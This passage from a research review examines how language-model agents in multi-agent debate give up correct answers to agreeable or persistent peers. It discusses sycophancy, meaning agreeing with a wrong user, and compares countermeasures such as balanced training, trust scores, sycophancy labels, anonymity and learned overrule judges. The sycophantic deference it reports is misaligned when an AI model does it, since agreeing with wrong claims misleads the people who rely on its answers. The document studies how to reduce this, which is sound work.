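Training only for resistance produced the lowest rate of false answers, but it also made the model much less accurate before anyone challenged it. That result varied widely between training runs. Balanced training made the model almost as resistant without this loss of accuracy.

Both tests reward resistance. A third test required the model to keep a right answer in half the cases and accept a correction in the other half. Balanced training raised average accuracy on this test across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%, while training only one of the two behaviors pushed models too far toward it. The balanced models were better at judging when to hold firm and when to defer, but still far from perfect.

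Whether this training helps depends on how often the agent is right when a peer disagrees. Suppose exactly one of the two is right, and the agent keeps a right answer 63.9% of the time and switches from a wrong one 63.9% of the time. It will then end up right in 63.9% of disagreements, however often it was right at the start. An agent that starts out right in 80% of its disagreements would therefore do better never to yield, while one that starts out right in 40% benefits from the training.

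Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also paired Llama-3.1-70B with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Without balanced training, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the wrong model spoke first. The training largely removed this effect and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. The larger model alone had scored 73.1% on a similar set of trivia questions, so most of the gain probably came from preventing the weaker model from lowering its accuracy. Voting is not a useful comparison here because two agents that disagree have no majority.

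The trained models switched mainly when they assigned a high probability to the peer's answer and a low one to their own, and were less affected by how confident the peer sounded. Their decisions to switch can be only as good as those probabilities. If two copies share a misconception, each will rate the other's wrong answer as likely.

More recent work suggests that the tendency to give up right answers starts early in a model's training. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo compared models trained to follow instructions with their base models. Both gave up right answers in a similar way, though the instruction training reduced the problem somewhat. Teaching a model when to yield therefore has to override a habit already present in the base model. *Learning from Self-Debate* instead trains how agents critique the arguments.

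### Trust scores based on past accuracy

A designer can also change how much weight agents' messages get without changing the agents themselves. Abedini and colleagues tested each agent on ten questions with known answers and squared the share it got right to get its trust score, so an agent with eight right answers scored 0.64. They attached the sender's score to every message and prompted agents to add up the scores behind each answer and choose the answer with the highest total, instead of following a simple majority.

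A second version had no initial test. All agents started with a score of 0.5, and the system updated the scores on a random fifth of the questions. The table shows how often ordinary agents gave up a right answer when one agent kept arguing for a wrong one, averaged over that agent's positions in the network.

| Model | No trust scores | Scores updated during use | Scores from ten test questions |
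|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% |

Scores from the initial test reduced the losses in every model. Updating the scores during use helped four models but made MiniMax-M2.5 worse, although Abedini and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across models. Scores that are not updated fail if an agent's reliability changes.

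Trust scores give more influence to agents that are right more often, but they do not adjust that influence for each question. They most easily handle an agent that always defends a wrong answer, because its score soon falls. The benefit should be smaller among agents of similar ability, whose scores differ mostly by chance, but this chance variation does little harm. If five agents are each right 80% of the time and their scores are based on ten questions, they still count as about 4.6 effective voices.

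The way the system turns accuracy into a score can matter more. With two possible answers and independent errors, Bayes' rule gives an agent with accuracy p a weight of

ln(p/(1 − p)).

An agent that is right 90% of the time has log-odds of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has log-odds of 0.41. If votes are weighted by log-odds, one 90% agent should outweigh three 60% agents that disagree with it, by 2.20 to 1.22, and it is right in 73% of such cases. Weighting by squared accuracy instead gives it 0.81 against their combined 1.08, so the group would follow the three less accurate agents.

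The experiment measured protection from one wrong agent, not the group's overall accuracy, and did not compare the method with a vote. A vote on the agents' first answers would probably have given similar protection with less computation, because only one agent was set up to be wrong and the others could answer the questions on their own.

### Warning agents about agreeable peers

Trust scores require questions with known answers. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, instead scored agents on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. They asked each model a question neutrally, then again with a user endorsing a different answer. A model scored higher the more often it sided with the user against its first answer.

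In the main experiment, a user gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters judged whether the user was right. The models then discussed the answer over several rounds, seeing only one another's one-word verdicts. Some groups also saw a label rating each peer from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic".

The labels raised the accuracy of the final majority by up to 10.5 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B gained the most, at 22 points. Kasprova and colleagues report a gain of 14% on 15 subjects that they had not used to calculate the scores.

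These gains may overstate the value of knowing which peers are sycophantic. The user was always wrong, so anything that made agents object more often counted as an improvement. Labeling a peer "very sycophantic" may simply remind an agent that agreeing with the user is suspect. Kasprova and colleagues report that real labels did better than random ones, but showing that the labels don't also make agents reject correct claims would require a test in which the user is sometimes right.

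Changes in influence support this concern. When an agent changed its verdict to match a peer's, the experimenters credited that peer with influence. With labels, Llama-3.1-8B lost influence over every other model. The smallest Llama lost influence over two models, kept it over two and gained some over the largest Qwen. The largest Qwen accounted for 17 to 23% of other models' changes without labels and 16 to 22% with them. The labels therefore reduced how often most models switched to the user's side, but did not consistently shift influence towards the strongest model.

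Without labels, accuracy fell as the discussion went on. A vote before the discussion would therefore have recovered part of the 10.5 points without labels and with fewer responses.

### Hiding who said what

Instead of using labels to tell agents more about their peers, a system can make debate anonymous, so that agents read every response, including their own previous one, without being told who wrote it. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) reports that anonymity generally reduces the rate at which agents abandon right answers more than it reduces the rate at which they correct wrong ones. Agents therefore change their answers less often overall, but the changes they still make are more useful.

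The flip formula shows why anonymity can help. Suppose 70% of agents are right. If 10% of them switch to a wrong answer in a round and 25% of the others correct theirs, accuracy rises by 0.5 percentage points. If anonymity lowers those rates to 6% and 22%, accuracy rises by 2.4 points. When more than half the agents are right, anonymity improves on ordinary debate if it lowers the rate of switching to wrong answers by more percentage points than the rate of correction.

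Anonymizing responses stops agents from giving extra weight to a response labelled as their own or deferring to one because it comes from another agent. These influences have little to do with the quality of an answer. According to *When Identity Skews Debate*, they build up over longer debates and can grow with the number of peers.

Hiding the agent's previous answer is a separate change from hiding the author, and it makes some models much easier to sway. Anonymity may also be a disadvantage when agents differ in ability, because it hides which responses come from the better ones. A designer could avoid this by attaching a trust score to each message without naming its author.

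Anonymous debate uses almost no more compute than ordinary debate, but it still takes several rounds of responses. To justify those rounds, it has to be more accurate than both ordinary debate and a vote with the same number of responses.

### Choosing whom each agent hears

*Group Perspective Matters* provides the most useful data on cost. After each round of its method, a program measures how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are. A small controller uses these similarities to choose which peers' responses each agent will read in the next round. A second controller adjusts how random each agent's choice of words is. Both controllers learn from questions with known answers, and the language models stay unchanged.

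Similarity shows which agents agree but not which are right, so the controller has to learn when agreement is a good sign and when to protect a minority from the majority. The results reported earlier suggest that it does learn this, since correct minorities gave in less often and wrong ones more often.

All the methods in the table use Qwen3-8B. Accuracy is the average over either four mathematics tests or four tests of general and scientific knowledge. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and they largely determine the cost.

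| Method | Mathematics | Tokens per question | Knowledge | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 62.3% | 1,500 | 61.7% | 800 |
| Simple vote among agents | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Vote over 16 answers | 66.6% | 23,700 | 66.9% | 11,900 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| Regulated debate | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

Ordinary debate used seven to eight times as many tokens as a simple vote, but was no more accurate in mathematics and less accurate on knowledge questions. Regulated debate was more accurate than both the smaller and the larger vote, and used fewer tokens than the larger one. Neither vote used the same number of tokens as regulated debate, but their mathematics scores differed by only 1.4 points despite a fivefold difference in tokens. A vote using 10,900 tokens, as regulated debate did, would therefore probably have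 scored about 66% in mathematics, about 6 points below regulated debate. The two votes are not fully comparable, because the smaller one combined agents with different assigned personas and the larger one repeated a single persona.

Two other methods in the comparison filter or weight messages by the models' confidence or by how predictable the text is to the models. They scored 63.5% and 65.1% on mathematics, no better than a simple vote, and used more than 20,000 tokens. This fits the evidence that confidence is a poor guide to which agent is right.

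The gains from regulated debate over a simple vote were uneven. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 93% to 94%. On AIME, a much harder competition, debate only matched the vote over 16 answers, but it used a third of the tokens. Most of the average gain came from the other two tests. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 73.5% on GSM-Hard, which resembles the training problems but has larger numbers, and from 74% to 85% on MATH-500.

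Part of the gain may not come from deference, because the method also adjusts the randomness of the agents' answers. Removing that adjustment lowered accuracy, though removing the choice of peers generally lowered it more. The token counts also exclude training the controllers, which matters less the more questions the system answers.

Regulated debate also beat ordinary debate with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by about 7 to 13 points while using fewer tokens. These tests compared it only with other forms of debate. Its advantage over a simple vote could be smaller, because ordinary debate did worse than a vote when Qwen3-8B answered knowledge questions.

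### Deciding when to overrule the majority

A system can also let agents debate as usual and correct for misplaced deference afterwards. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, trained a program to decide when the minority's answer should replace the majority's. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions and discussed them for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these (25.5%).

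The majority was right on 74.3% of all questions. Accuracy would have risen to 84.3% if the program had overruled the majority in all the cases where the lone agent was right, and only in those. To detect a weak majority, the program checks the debate record for signs such as how often agents changed sides, how many endorsements each side received and whether the minority brought new arguments. GPT-4o also rates the reasoning on both sides without seeing the correct answer.

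The program overruled 48 majorities, 39 of them rightly and 9 wrongly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points. When He, Qiao and colleagues instead let GPT-4o read the debates and decide, it corrected 70 wrong majorities but overturned 94 right ones, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

This difference arises because the majority was right in 511 split votes and a minority was right in 175. Overruling the majority therefore improves accuracy only if the judge is more than 2.9 times as likely to do so when the minority is right as when the majority is right.

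| Judge | Overruled when the minority was right | Overruled when the majority was right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 18.4% | 2.2 |
| *Minority Sentinel* | 22.3% | 1.8% | 12.7 |

GPT-4o could tell correct majorities from incorrect ones to some extent, but it intervened too often given its limited ability to do so. The trained program found fewer of the cases where the minority was right, but it still did better because it rarely intervened when the majority was right.

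The 1.71-point gain is probably somewhat optimistic, because He, Qiao and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of the six tests using the same results on which they measured the gain. With one threshold for all six tests, also chosen from those results, the gain was 1.08 points. The benefit also varied by subject. In school mathematics, the program corrected 11 majorities without a mistake, but it made only one correction in 332 questions on a test of what pronouns refer to.

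The program does not change how stubborn the agents are, but it can restore a minority answer only if at least one dissenter keeps that answer through the debate. The experiment compared the program with a vote taken after the debate, when each of the three agents had written three responses. It did not test a vote among nine independent answers, which would have required the same number of responses.
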